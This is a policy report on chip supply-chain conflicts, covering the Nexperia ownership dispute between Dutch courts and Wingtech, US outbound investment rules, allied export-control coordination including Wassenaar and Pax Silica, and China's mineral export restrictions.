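On 30 September 2025, a day after the Affiliates Rule took effect, the Dutch economy ministry invoked the Goods Availability Act, a rarely used Cold War law. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, the order let the ministry block or reverse decisions by Nexperia's management, and Wingtech kept its shares, though some accounts describe the move as a seizure.

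The ministry cited serious shortcomings in how Nexperia was run and a risk that Europe would lose critical skills. China Daily's *Talks prompt Dutch action on Nexperia* adds that the Dutch feared the chief executive was trying to move European operations to China. It also quotes analysts who thought the American rule could have prompted the order. The Amsterdam court's ruling of October 2025 gives that view some support. It recorded that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to get an exemption. The Dutch government said Washington had no part in its decision. That could be true despite what the American officials said, since the chief executive's conduct gave the Dutch their own reasons to act.

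Nexperia's other managers brought a separate case over the conduct of Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive. They took it to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes over how companies are run. According to The Insider, the Dutch newspaper NRC reported from court papers that Zhang made Nexperia order more than $200 million of wafers from a Shanghai factory he owned, although its managers thought it needed less than $100 million. He then dismissed finance executives and the chief lawyer who objected.

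The court suspended Zhang and gave an independent administrator the votes attached to nearly all of Wingtech's shares. In February 2026 it kept those measures in place and ordered a full investigation into suspected mismanagement, according to a Reuters report retold in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *КМГ*. The court expected the investigation to take months. The minister could suspend his own order to calm a trade dispute, but he could not restore Wingtech's votes because the court had transferred them.

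### Two stoppages and a split

China responded in early October 2025 by banning exports of the chips that Nexperia packaged there. China's commerce ministry has since maintained that improper Dutch interference in the company caused the whole problem. The ban affected carmakers within weeks. Volkswagen and Jaguar Land Rover said it would affect them directly, according to MEXC's *Tiongkok Memberikan Pengecualian untuk Chip Mobil Nexperia Setelah Ketegangan dengan UE*, an Indonesian summary of a BBC report. A diode may cost a few cents, but a car cannot leave the factory without it, and carmakers test a new supplier's parts for months before using them. By 9 November China had announced exemptions for chips that go into cars.

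Meanwhile, Nexperia's headquarters halted wafer shipments to Dongguan on 26 October. Nexperia said the Chinese units had refused to pay for wafers already delivered and had opened unauthorized bank accounts. Wingtech said the overseas company no longer followed its owner's instructions and had disrupted production. The two accounts are largely compatible, because by late October the Chinese managers answered to Wingtech and the Dutch managers answered to a court that had taken away Wingtech's votes.

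The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, which the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, called a "show of goodwill". China's commerce minister called it a first step. Wingtech asked the ministry to revoke the order permanently and to stop supporting the court case. Wafer shipments did not resume, because the court's measures still stood and the two managements no longer trusted each other.

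Each side then began building the capacity it lacked. Nexperia China found local wafer suppliers and began small-batch production on 12-inch wafers in March 2026, about five months after the cutoff. Nexperia's European factories use 6-inch and 8-inch wafers, which hold fewer chips. At a product launch in August, the Chinese unit said it had delivered more than 40 billion chips in eleven months and was close to making everything locally, according to China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026). Wingtech was more cautious in its half-year report, where it expected its shortage of transistor wafers to narrow only gradually from the second half of the year, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). Nexperia, meanwhile, is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hiring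 outside manufacturers.

The dispute has changed where simple chips are made. Packaging for the European wafers is shifting to Southeast Asia. Chinese foundries have won orders that used to go to Germany and Britain, even though the Dutch government intervened partly to stop production from moving to China.

Wingtech has also suffered heavily. Its revenue fell 94 percent in the first half of 2026, to about 1.5 billion yuan, and it lost 406 million yuan. Part of the fall in revenue came from Wingtech's sale of much of its phone-assembly business in 2025. But its auditor could not verify 57 percent of its assets, most of them in Nexperia companies that Wingtech cannot access.

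### Rival orders from Dongguan and Amsterdam

In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia, related companies and three executives in Dongguan, seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and to regain control of Nexperia. The suit relies on China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets Chinese companies claim damages from those who carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. A Dutch manager can therefore face a claim in China for obeying a Dutch minister.

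In August the Dongguan court froze 2.14 billion yuan of shares that Nexperia and its equipment arm ITEC hold in five Chinese companies. The freeze runs until August 2029, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*, nobody can sell or restructure those holdings before then unless the court lifts it. Nexperia replied that its daily business was unaffected because those companies were already operating outside its control. That is probably right, but the freeze matters more for a settlement, because any formal division of the company would have to go through the Dongguan court.

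In a stock-exchange filing of 4 November 2026, Wingtech said the court-appointed officials now running Nexperia had proposed dividing the company under a plan called "Two Circles". Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies, while outside investors would take control of the rest and leave Wingtech a minority stake. Wingtech called this expropriation. The officials denied that they were trying to expropriate Wingtech or preparing to split the company, and accused it of misrepresenting confidential talks. They argued that Wingtech and local managers had already cut off the Chinese units. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports both accounts and notes that the officials never mention Two Circles by name.

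On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber confirmed that the officials may look for a long-term solution, including by asking investors about a majority or minority stake, and barred Wingtech from obstructing them. It gave Wingtech seven days to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan, one demanding that the Amsterdam investigation stop and the other demanding all of Nexperia's shares, free of charge, if the investigation continued. The court also barred Wingtech from using a Dongguan ruling of 2 November to stop Nexperia from selling patents or other assets. Most of these duties carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total.

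Wingtech said it would appeal. It called the ruling a cross-border anti-suit injunction, an order by one country's court barring someone from suing in another country, and said the ruling had no legal effect in China. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that the company also warned that anyone who helps breach the Chinese orders may be liable under Chinese law. An investor with business in China would have to weigh that risk before buying part of Nexperia.

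The officials' main argument against returning control to Wingtech is that export controls in several countries where Nexperia does business might prevent it from operating. The American Affiliates Rule is the obvious example. If the rule returns in January 2027 and Wingtech still owns at least half of Nexperia, Nexperia will need licences for American goods regardless of who holds the votes, because the rule depends only on ownership. A sale that left Wingtech with less than half would take Nexperia out of the rule, so the rule's possible return strengthens the case for the restructuring that Wingtech calls expropriation.

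### What a maker of simple chips has to do with advanced ones

The British government had authority over the whole business in Newport. The Dutch minister and the Amsterdam court could act against Nexperia's headquarters, but neither could make the managers in Dongguan follow instructions. Like Nexperia's chips, advanced chips often cross a border between the wafer factory and the packaging plant, so a government that takes over one can lose control of the other, as the Dutch did.

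In a similar dispute over advanced chips, whoever held the wafers would have more leverage. Nexperia China replaced its European wafers fairly quickly because many Chinese foundries can make simple transistors, but a packaging plant cut off from TSMC's newest wafers would have almost no other source. China also has less to withhold at the packaging stage, since most advanced packaging for AI processors takes place in Taiwan. It could still withhold the cheap power transistors and diodes that AI servers also need, which would leave server makers in much the same position as carmakers in October 2025.

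## How governments restrict their own companies' investment in China

Since January 2025 the United States has used outbound screening to ban some American investments in Chinese chipmakers and make investors report others. Inbound screening can stop a Chinese company from buying a Western chipmaker, but it does not apply when an American fund buys shares in a Chinese one. Export controls mostly do not apply to such a deal either, because they cover goods, software and technical information, not money.

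Congress considered restricting U.S. investment in China in 2018, as part of the law that widened CFIUS's powers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*, lawmakers weakened or dropped the outbound provisions, partly under pressure from business, and reformed export controls instead. They later returned to the idea, in part because Americans were investing in Chinese chip and biotechnology companies.

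### Why money needs its own rules

China has its own money for chips. In 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The American case for restrictions is therefore mainly about what investors bring besides money. The current U.S. rules, the Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, list management help, access to talent and other investors, entry to markets, and a higher standing that makes it easier to raise more money.

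A venture capital fund buys stakes in young companies and expects to help them grow. One of its partners may sit on a company's board, find it a head of sales and introduce it to customers. Export controls would apply if the partner handed over restricted chip designs, but not if the partner only advised the company on whom to hire.

The argument is much weaker for a fund that buys shares on a stock exchange, because the fund usually has no contact with the company and its money goes to whoever sold the shares. The rules largely exempt such purchases.

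### The rules in force

President Biden ordered the US outbound investment programme in August 2023, and the Treasury's regulations, known as Part 850, took effect on 2 January 2025. They cover investments connected to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, in chips, quantum technology and AI.

The rules apply to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to companies formed under US law, and to anyone in the United States. An American company must report notifiable investments by the foreign companies it controls and take all reasonable steps to prevent banned ones. The company receiving the investment can be Chinese, or based elsewhere and at least half Chinese-owned, so a Chinese chip designer cannot escape the rules just by registering in Singapore.

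The law firm Akin lists the types of deal covered in *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026). They include buying shares, making loans that can turn into shares, forming joint ventures and investing in foreign funds that are likely to invest in restricted companies. They also include building or expanding a plant in China for a restricted activity, which most directly affects where companies put their plants. An American company could not open an advanced packaging plant in Suzhou, for example, though an exception for transfers within a company lets it keep supporting a plant it already has. Companies that take American factory grants face separate limits on expanding in China.

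The investor has to find out what the Chinese company makes and decide whether the rules ban the deal, because the Treasury does not clear deals in advance as CFIUS does. If the deal is allowed but must be reported, the investor has 30 days after closing to report it, so the Treasury learns about it too late to negotiate conditions. The rules also treat investors as knowing what they could have learned through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry".

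Whether an investment in a Chinese chip company is banned or must only be reported to the government depends on what the company does. *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*, a chart of the current rules by the law firm Pillsbury, gives the thresholds. For processors and other logic chips, the ban starts at the 16/14-nanometre node and also covers any chip with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat. For NAND, the flash memory that stores data in phones and computers, the threshold is based on the number of layers. For DRAM, it is based on "half-pitch", half the distance between neighbouring lines in the memory array.

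| What the Chinese company does | Rules since January 2025 | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Develops chip-design software | Banned | Banned |
| Makes machines for volume fabrication or advanced packaging | Banned | Banned |
| Makes other chipmaking equipment | Generally outside the rules | Notifiable |
| Makes parts or materials for lithography machines | Banned if exclusively for EUV | Banned if for EUV or DUV |
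| Fabricates logic chips | Banned at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors | Advanced chips still banned |
| Fabricates NAND | Banned at 128 layers or more | Advanced chips still banned |
| Fabricates DRAM | Banned at 18 nm half-pitch or below | Banned by technical parameters instead of node |
| Develops or produces HBM | Not named; depends on the process and packaging | Banned above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre |
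| Uses advanced packaging on any chip | Banned | Banned |
| Designs, fabricates or packages any other chip | Notifiable | Notifiable, with testing added |

The last row covers a lot of ordinary business. For example, a fund that buys a stake in a Chinese designer of washing-machine chips has to notify the Treasury. If the Chinese company is on the Entity List or certain other American lists, the deal is banned, as Legal 500's *Outbound Investment 2.0* (2026) explains.

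### The COINS Act and the proposed rules

Until late 2025 the US programme rested on a president's emergency powers, so a later president could have ended it by order. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which became law on 18 December 2025, put the programme into statute. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* notes that the act leaves the executive branch wide discretion over the details.

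The act also authorized $150 million for the Treasury in each of the next two fiscal years. Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) compares this with a budget of about $45 million for CFIUS in fiscal 2025. Judging by the amount, Congress seems to expect much more monitoring than the programme has had so far, though it must still appropriate the money.

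In October 2026 the Treasury proposed new regulations, Part 851, to replace the current ones, Part 850. It is taking comments until 7 December and must issue a final rule by 13 March 2027. Part 850 applies until the new rules take effect.

Treasury's proposed rule would extend the ban to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), photonic chips, which handle light, and chips hardened against radiation. Mayer Brown's *Treasury Releases Proposed Rule To Implement COINS Act* (2026) also lists chips made from silicon carbide and several other compound materials. The current rules already cover some of these chips.

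The change to lithography may matter more for China's factories. The current ban covers parts and materials only if they are exclusively for EUV, and Chinese chipmakers have not been able to buy EUV machines. The proposal would extend the ban to parts and materials for DUV, which their production lines use. It would prohibit an American fund from investing in a Chinese maker of photoresist for immersion DUV, which the fund can probably do today without reporting it.

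The Treasury already bans American investment in Chinese makers of machines for volume fabrication and advanced packaging. The proposal would require investors to notify the Treasury when they invest in makers of equipment below that level, such as machines for ordinary packaging. This would give the Treasury its first regular information about American investment in that part of the Chinese industry.

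Chip companies could also fall under the proposal's AI provisions. A September 2026 executive order requires agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI". The proposal bans investment in Chinese developers of any "SI system", however modest, and counts autonomous vehicles as SI systems. Investment in a Chinese company that designs simple car chips and also develops driving software would move from the notifiable category to the banned one.

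The proposal also widens the use of government lists. It adds the Department of War's list of Chinese military companies and bans a deal that would otherwise only require notification if any affiliate or subsidiary of the target is on a relevant list. This could matter more than any technical threshold for the many Chinese chip companies that belong to large groups with state shareholders.

According to A&O Shearman's *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), the proposal also covers companies that the Chinese government, or certain other Chinese persons, can direct by contract or other means, with no percentage threshold. BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule depends only on ownership, so a company could fall outside that rule and still be off limits to American investors under the proposal.

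The proposal is looser in a few places. It exempts notifiable deals of up to $50,000, counting all payments to the company over 12 months, as well as certain bank lending and share underwriting. Investors could also ask the Treasury whether a deal is banned. But National Law Review (2026) notes that they could ask only once the main terms were in a binding document, and the answer would not bind the Treasury. Investors would therefore have to commit to a deal before learning whether the Treasury considered it legal, presumably with a clause that let them withdraw.

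### An American fund and a Chinese HBM maker

Suppose an American venture fund wants to pay $20 million for 5 percent of a private Chinese company that makes DRAM and stacks it into HBM. Part 850 does not mention HBM, so whether the deal is allowed depends on how the company makes it. The deal is banned if the company fabricates the DRAM at 18 nanometres or below. It is also banned if the company uses an older process, because stacking the memory counts as advanced packaging.

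The proposal would change whether the fund could invest in a company that does only part of this work, such as one that designs HBM and pays others to fabricate and stack it. The current ban on chip design is tied mainly to performance thresholds for AI processors, which memory chips do not meet, so the fund could probably invest and report the deal within 30 days. Under the proposal, developing HBM would be enough to trigger the ban.

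The threshold of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre would exempt very little high-bandwidth memory. A stack of HBM3, which came into use in 2022, moves up to 819 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 110 square millimetres, or more than 7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Akin notes that the proposal also replaces the 18-nanometre test for ordinary DRAM with technical parameters, which should leave less room for dispute over how a memory maker labels its process.

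If the HBM maker were listed in Shanghai, the fund could buy its shares on the exchange under both the current rules and the proposal. K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) says the exception for publicly traded securities would stay essentially as it is, so the new bans would most affect private companies and those preparing to list. The fund would lose the exception if it also received a board seat or other rights beyond the usual protections for small shareholders. McDermott's *OISP's publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act* notes that the same limit applies when a listed company sells additional shares.

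The proposal would also let American banks hold shares briefly while they help a company list. An American bank could therefore help the HBM maker go public, and American funds could buy its shares once trading began, though neither could have invested in it while it was private. This fits the theory that the danger lies in investors' hands-on help. But early investors will pay more for shares they know they can later sell to Americans, so the company still gets some benefit from American money.

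If the fund made the private investment anyway, the Treasury could fine it up to twice the value of the deal, or $40 million, and could make it sell the stake.

### Use so far

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications for chips and AI combined in the programme's first 21 months. They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, and individual investors and entrepreneurs. CFIUS handled more than three times as many transactions in 2025 alone. The low number could mean that few Americans were still making these investments, that they avoided deals they would have to report, or that some did not report their deals.

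Torres Trade Law's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors* (2025) says Treasury officials contacted venture and private-equity firms within months of the outbound investment rules taking effect. They reportedly asked Benchmark, a Silicon Valley fund, about its investment in the AI company Manus.

The first penalty came in July 2026, and the Treasury announced it on 7 October. Amidi, the parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play Tech Center, paid $200,000 for not reporting that a Chinese fund it owned had invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. According to National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), the investment itself appears to have been legal, and the Treasury found it through its own monitoring.

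The case did not involve chips, but it affects chip investors. Legal 500's *Treasury's First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026) notes that the current rules have no general minimum deal size. The proposed $50,000 exception would not have helped Amidi, and the proposal would probably have banned the investment.

### Investment before and after the rules

American investors took part in many Chinese technology deals before the restrictions. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted 401 investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021 that included American investors, about 17 percent of all investments in those companies. These deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of the total. Americans usually invested alongside others, though, and deals with only American investors raised about 7 percent of the total.

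The decline began well before January 2025. PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment, put American venture capital investment in China at $32.9 billion in 2021 and $9.7 billion in 2022, the year before President Biden's order. These totals cover all industries and may include other investors' money in the same deals, so the trend is more reliable than the amounts.

China tightened control over its technology companies in 2021 and made foreign listings harder, and its pandemic lockdowns hurt the economy. American politicians were already debating outbound limits, which may have frightened off some investors before any rules existed. Most of the fall in investment came before January 2025, so simply comparing the years before and after that date would be a poor measure of the rules' effect.

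### Taiwan, South Korea and the European Union

Taiwan's controls affect where factories are built much more directly, because they govern which manufacturing process a company may use abroad. Taiwanese chipmakers have long needed government approval for plants in China. TSMC got permission in 2016 to build a 16-nanometre factory in Nanjing, when it was about to move to 10 nanometres at home.

In April 2025 Taiwan's legislature amended the Industrial Innovation Act to give the government clearer powers to refuse large investments by Taiwanese companies abroad, in any country, on national security grounds. Officials first described a rule that overseas plants must stay one generation behind the newest process in Taiwan, and in late 2025 they described a gap of two generations. If 2 nanometres is the newest generation, a one-generation rule limits overseas plants to 3 nanometres and a two-generation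 rule limits them to 4 or 5.

This rule can delay the arrival of a new process in Arizona or Japan, but it does not stop TSMC from building there, because an older process becomes available for export each time a new one starts up in Taiwan. The rule is compatible with TSMC's very large American investment plans as long as TSMC keeps moving to new processes at home and Taiwan counts process generations generously.

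South Korea controls transfers of technology under a 2006 law that lets the government designate "national core technologies", including processes for making advanced memory. A company needs approval to transfer one of these technologies abroad if it developed the technology with state research money. If it used its own money, it must report the transfer, and the government can stop it. These rules apply when Samsung or SK hynix takes a new process to one of its Chinese factories, regardless of who paid for the factory.

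They also cover employees who leave with what they know. Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung staff over the transfer of DRAM processes to China's CXMT. An outbound investment rule would not have covered those cases, because the technology moved without any Korean investment.

The European Union has only asked for information. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments in chips, AI and quantum technology outside the Union, including deals made since the start of 2021, and report in full by the end of June 2026. The recommendation is not binding, and the Commission did not ask governments to block any deals, so a European fund can make many investments that are illegal for an American one.

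### Whether other investors replace the Americans

The main objection to the American rules rests on that gap. If a Chinese chip company can get the same money from Europe, the Gulf or its own government, a ban mostly costs American investors their returns. The objection looks right where only money is involved. In the Georgetown figures, American investors in Chinese AI companies nearly always had partners who could have put in more, and the Chinese state has been paying for chip factories on a scale that venture funds cannot match.

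Management help and contacts should be harder to replace, but they can survive a formal break with an American investor. Before Benchmark invested in Manus, the company had raised money from HSG, formerly the Chinese arm of the American venture firm Sequoia. Sequoia separated from HSG while a congressional committee was examining Sequoia's Chinese investments. HSG's partners kept their experience and contacts, and went on investing in Chinese technology companies under another name.

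The rules cover part of this problem. An American citizen who works for a foreign fund may not knowingly direct it into a deal that would be illegal for an American company. The proposal would also require these citizens to report notifiable deals. A Chinese fund can keep its American partners out of those decisions or hire fewer Americans.

The ban probably most affects young companies whose founders want a well-known American backer to help them sell abroad. A lack of advanced machines limits a large memory maker much more than a lack of investors does, and investment rules cannot keep those machines out if Japan or the Netherlands will sell them.

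## How allies agree on what to control

American, Japanese and Dutch companies compete in several kinds of chipmaking machine, so a Chinese buyer refused in one country can often look for a substitute in another. Each government decides under its own law what its companies may export, and allies have tried to coordinate those decisions in three ways. The Wassenaar Arrangement gives 42 states a common list of goods to control. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached a private understanding in 2023. Since December 2025, a larger American-led group called Pax Silica has been signing broad declarations.

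### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement began in 1996 and replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee in which Western governments could veto each other's sales to the Soviet bloc. Its members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, Russia and nearly all of the European Union. China, Taiwan, Israel and Singapore are not members.

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on one list of weapons and another of dual-use goods. Each government then writes the lists into its own law and decides alone whether to license a sale. Members report some refusals to each other, but one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. The founding document also says that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", so two members applying the same list can make opposite decisions about the same Chinese customer.

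The Wassenaar list's technical thresholds leave out some lithography machines that can make advanced chips. The list covers any machine that prints with light of a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes EUV. At 193 nanometres or longer, it covers a machine only if the smallest feature the machine can print, calculated as 0.35 times the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, is 45 nanometres or less. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. An immersion DUV machine uses 193-nanometre light and has an aperture of 1.35, which gives about 50 nanometres, so the list does not cover it. Chipmakers have nevertheless used such machines to make 7-nanometre chips by exposing each layer several times.

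Members propose changes during the year and adopt them by consensus at a December meeting, so a single objection can block a change. In December 2021 they added software for designing gate-all-around transistors, the type used at the newest nodes. Two months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and since then the members have agreed on little of importance. The discussions are confidential, but Western officials say Russia has blocked proposals.

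The European Union had the same problem, because its dual-use list largely copies Wassenaar's. Several governments, including Spain in 2023 and France, Britain and the United States in 2024, got around the blockage by adopting similar national controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking tools. The American rule waives the licence for countries with equivalent rules. In September 2025 the European Commission added the blocked items to the EU list. Russia cannot block these controls, but each government has to write its own, so the wording and starting dates differ.

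### The 2023 understanding

The United States restricted sales to advanced Chinese chip factories in October 2022, before its allies had agreed to do the same. American toolmakers complained that they would lose orders to Tokyo Electron and other foreign rivals. In January 2023 officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands met in Washington and reached an understanding that Japan and the Netherlands would add their own controls. The three governments never published it, so outsiders have to infer its contents from the national rules that followed.

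| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2022, tightened in October 2023 | July 2023 | September 2023 |
| What needs a licence | Listed chips and machines, and almost any American item for an advanced Chinese factory | 23 types of machine for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection | Newer immersion DUV machines and some deposition machines |
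| Destinations | Mainly China and countries under American arms embargoes | Everywhere, with simpler licensing for 42 countries and regions | Everywhere outside the EU |
| Servicing | Americans need a licence to support advanced Chinese factories | No similar limit on Japanese citizens | No similar limit on Dutch citizens |

The Japanese and Dutch rules depend mainly on the machine, while the American rules also depend on the factory that will use it. Suppose SMIC wants an etching machine for an advanced production line, and a Japanese company offers one just below the listed specification. The company can probably sell it, unless Japanese officials step in under their general powers. An American company would need a licence to sell almost any machine for that line. If the Japanese machine met the specification, the company would need a licence to sell it even to a Chinese factory making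 simple car chips.

Servicing was the other large difference. In October 2022 ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, but the new American rule did not stop their Dutch colleagues. Japan and the Netherlands require licences for some parts, software and technical information, which can delay repairs. Neither adopted a general ban on its citizens working in advanced Chinese factories, though Washington has since pressed both to restrict servicing further.

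The controls also took effect slowly. The Dutch rule came into force more than seven months after the January meeting, and ASML had licences to keep shipping some of the newly controlled machines until the end of 2023. Chinese chipmakers used the delay to buy machines. South Korea and Germany were not part of the understanding, although South Korean companies make chip tools and German companies supply ASML with lenses and lasers.

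Still, three governments restricted immersion DUV, which Wassenaar's 42 members had left off their list.

### The licences for two ASML machines

The Dutch rule of 2023 covered the newer immersion DUV machines, starting with ASML's NXT:2000i. It set a limit of 1.5 nanometres on overlay, which is how precisely a machine places one layer on top of another. Two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, were slightly less precise and needed no Dutch licence.

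In October 2023 the United States extended its own limit to 2.4 nanometres, which covered both ASML models when they were going to advanced factories in China. It claimed authority over machines containing any American parts, so ASML needed American permission to ship them from the Netherlands. The rule exempted machines that the exporting country controlled itself.

The Dutch government used that exception. From 7 September 2024 it required its own licence for the two models, so ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington. ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its financial results. Sales to Chinese customers still needed approval, but a Dutch minister now made the decision. The Dutch rule was broader in one way, because it applied regardless of the kind of factory ordering the machine.

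### Pax Silica and its signatories

The State Department launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, runs it. The first seven signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, according to Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI, 2025). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, India in February and the Philippines in April. At a summit in June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), Helberg announced nine more: the European Commission, the Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama.

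Reports give different sizes for the group, partly because it has produced three documents and a different set of governments signed each.

| Document | Date | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025, still open | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Supply chains, investment security and fair competition |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | June 2026 | 35 | Promoting AI |
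| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 | Protecting sensitive technologies and infrastructure |

Pax Silica's membership is hard to count because a government can take part without signing the main declaration. Estonia, for example, signed the AI statement and became an observer, according to its foreign ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists 25 members. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* gives the same total, 24 countries plus the European Union, but then adds Taiwan. The AI statement has 35 signatories, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026), and some news reports have mistaken that figure for the membership.

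Taiwan has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration, but its deputy minister of digital affairs attended the June summit, and Focus Taiwan (2026) calls it a "non-signatory participant". In a joint statement with the United States on 27 January 2026, Taiwan agreed to "endorse the principles of the Pax Silica Declaration" and to work closely with the signatories. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* notes that American officials have hinted Taiwan may sign later. Most of the signatories have no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, which is probably part of the reason it has not signed.

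Taiwan can align its export controls with those of allies without signing an agreement. It is also outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, but its control list closely follows the European one, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted customers. However, it has no vote in the group's decisions, which could matter if the working groups start to discuss where companies should build advanced factories.

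### What the signatories have promised

The *Pax Silica Declaration* has no list of goods, technical thresholds or licensing rules. The closest it comes to export controls is the sentence "We understand the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies". Each government therefore keeps its own policy. The signatories also say they intend to strengthen cooperation by "taking complementary actions as appropriate", which lets each of them decide what is appropriate. On the supply side, they "will endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to AI technology.

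Singapore's digital ministry called the declaration "non-binding" when it signed. The Lithuanian foreign ministry's *Dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis kritinių mineralų ir retųjų žemės elementų* (2026), a memo asking the government to consider joining, says the declaration is not a treaty and creates no rights or obligations under international or national law. The ministry still recommended signing because it expected closer ties with Washington and more foreign investment.

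The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* has even less to do with controls. It expresses the governments' "desire" for an approach to AI that encourages entrepreneurship. According to The National, Helberg said that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction".

The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration are the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They defined "sensitive technologies" as goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to SI supply chains, according to the full text carried by Tulsa Today, a local news site. A technology qualifies if its theft or transfer would, for example, give a hostile actor "a meaningful military or intelligence advantage". According to a footnote, SI means artificial intelligence for some participants.

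The signatories affirmed that "the safeguarding of these sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared endeavor". They resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, covering:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of SI in important industries
- cooperation across the SI supply chain
- safe harbors and supply chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of SI

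The last of these seems the most likely place to discuss export controls, though none of the five has them in its title. The definition is also too broad to be useful to an exporter. An immersion DUV machine clearly fits it, but so might a cleaning machine or a drum of photoresist, and the declaration does not require anyone to license any of these.

The Netherlands, Germany and the European Union did not sign in San Francisco. The ten signatories therefore include two of the three governments behind the 2023 understanding, but not the Dutch government, which licenses exports of ASML's machines. Four of the ten (Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) are outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, so the declaration brings in governments that don't help write Wassenaar's common control list.

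### The fund and the Luzon zone

On 26 March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the announcement is not an appropriation by Congress, and could not confirm from public records that the department had spent or committed any of the money. Even if fully spent, $250 million would cover only about 1 percent of the cost of a $25 billion chip factory. It could go further in minerals or packaging, where plants cost much less.

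The best-known site is a 4,000-acre economic security zone on the Philippine island of Luzon. The initiative presents it as its first "AI-native" industrial hub (Asia Society, 2026). According to Bean, the site could host chip packaging, mineral refining and automated manufacturing at lower labour costs. The Philippines already packages simple chips, so chip packaging is more plausible there than a wafer factory. But Bean also mentions early stumbles and says the partnerships with companies still need to be finalized.

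PaxPass, a smaller project, has more to do with enforcement. It is a planned system for checking cargo, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million in American funding. Shippers would submit records that software checks for signs of risk, and approved cargo would clear customs faster. Applications closed in August, and by mid-November Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm a recipient. Bean thinks tracking shipments could help governments enforce export controls. Smugglers have no reason to enrol, though, so the gain would come mostly from giving customs officers more time to inspect other cargo.

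### China's restrictions on minerals

China has answered chip controls with controls on materials. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its rule, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium. It added antimony in September 2024. In December 2024, a day after the United States widened its chip controls, China banned exports of all three to the United States and warned companies in other countries not to pass them on.

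China produces nearly all the world's newly refined gallium, which is used in radar and power chips. It is also the largest producer of germanium, used in fibre-optic cable and infrared lenses, and of antimony, used in flame retardants and ammunition. AI processors contain very little of any of these. China's dominance in rare earths, of which it refines about 90 percent of the world's supply, is a greater threat to advanced chips because chipmaking machines use rare-earth magnets in their motors and the chambers of etching machines have coatings made with yttrium.

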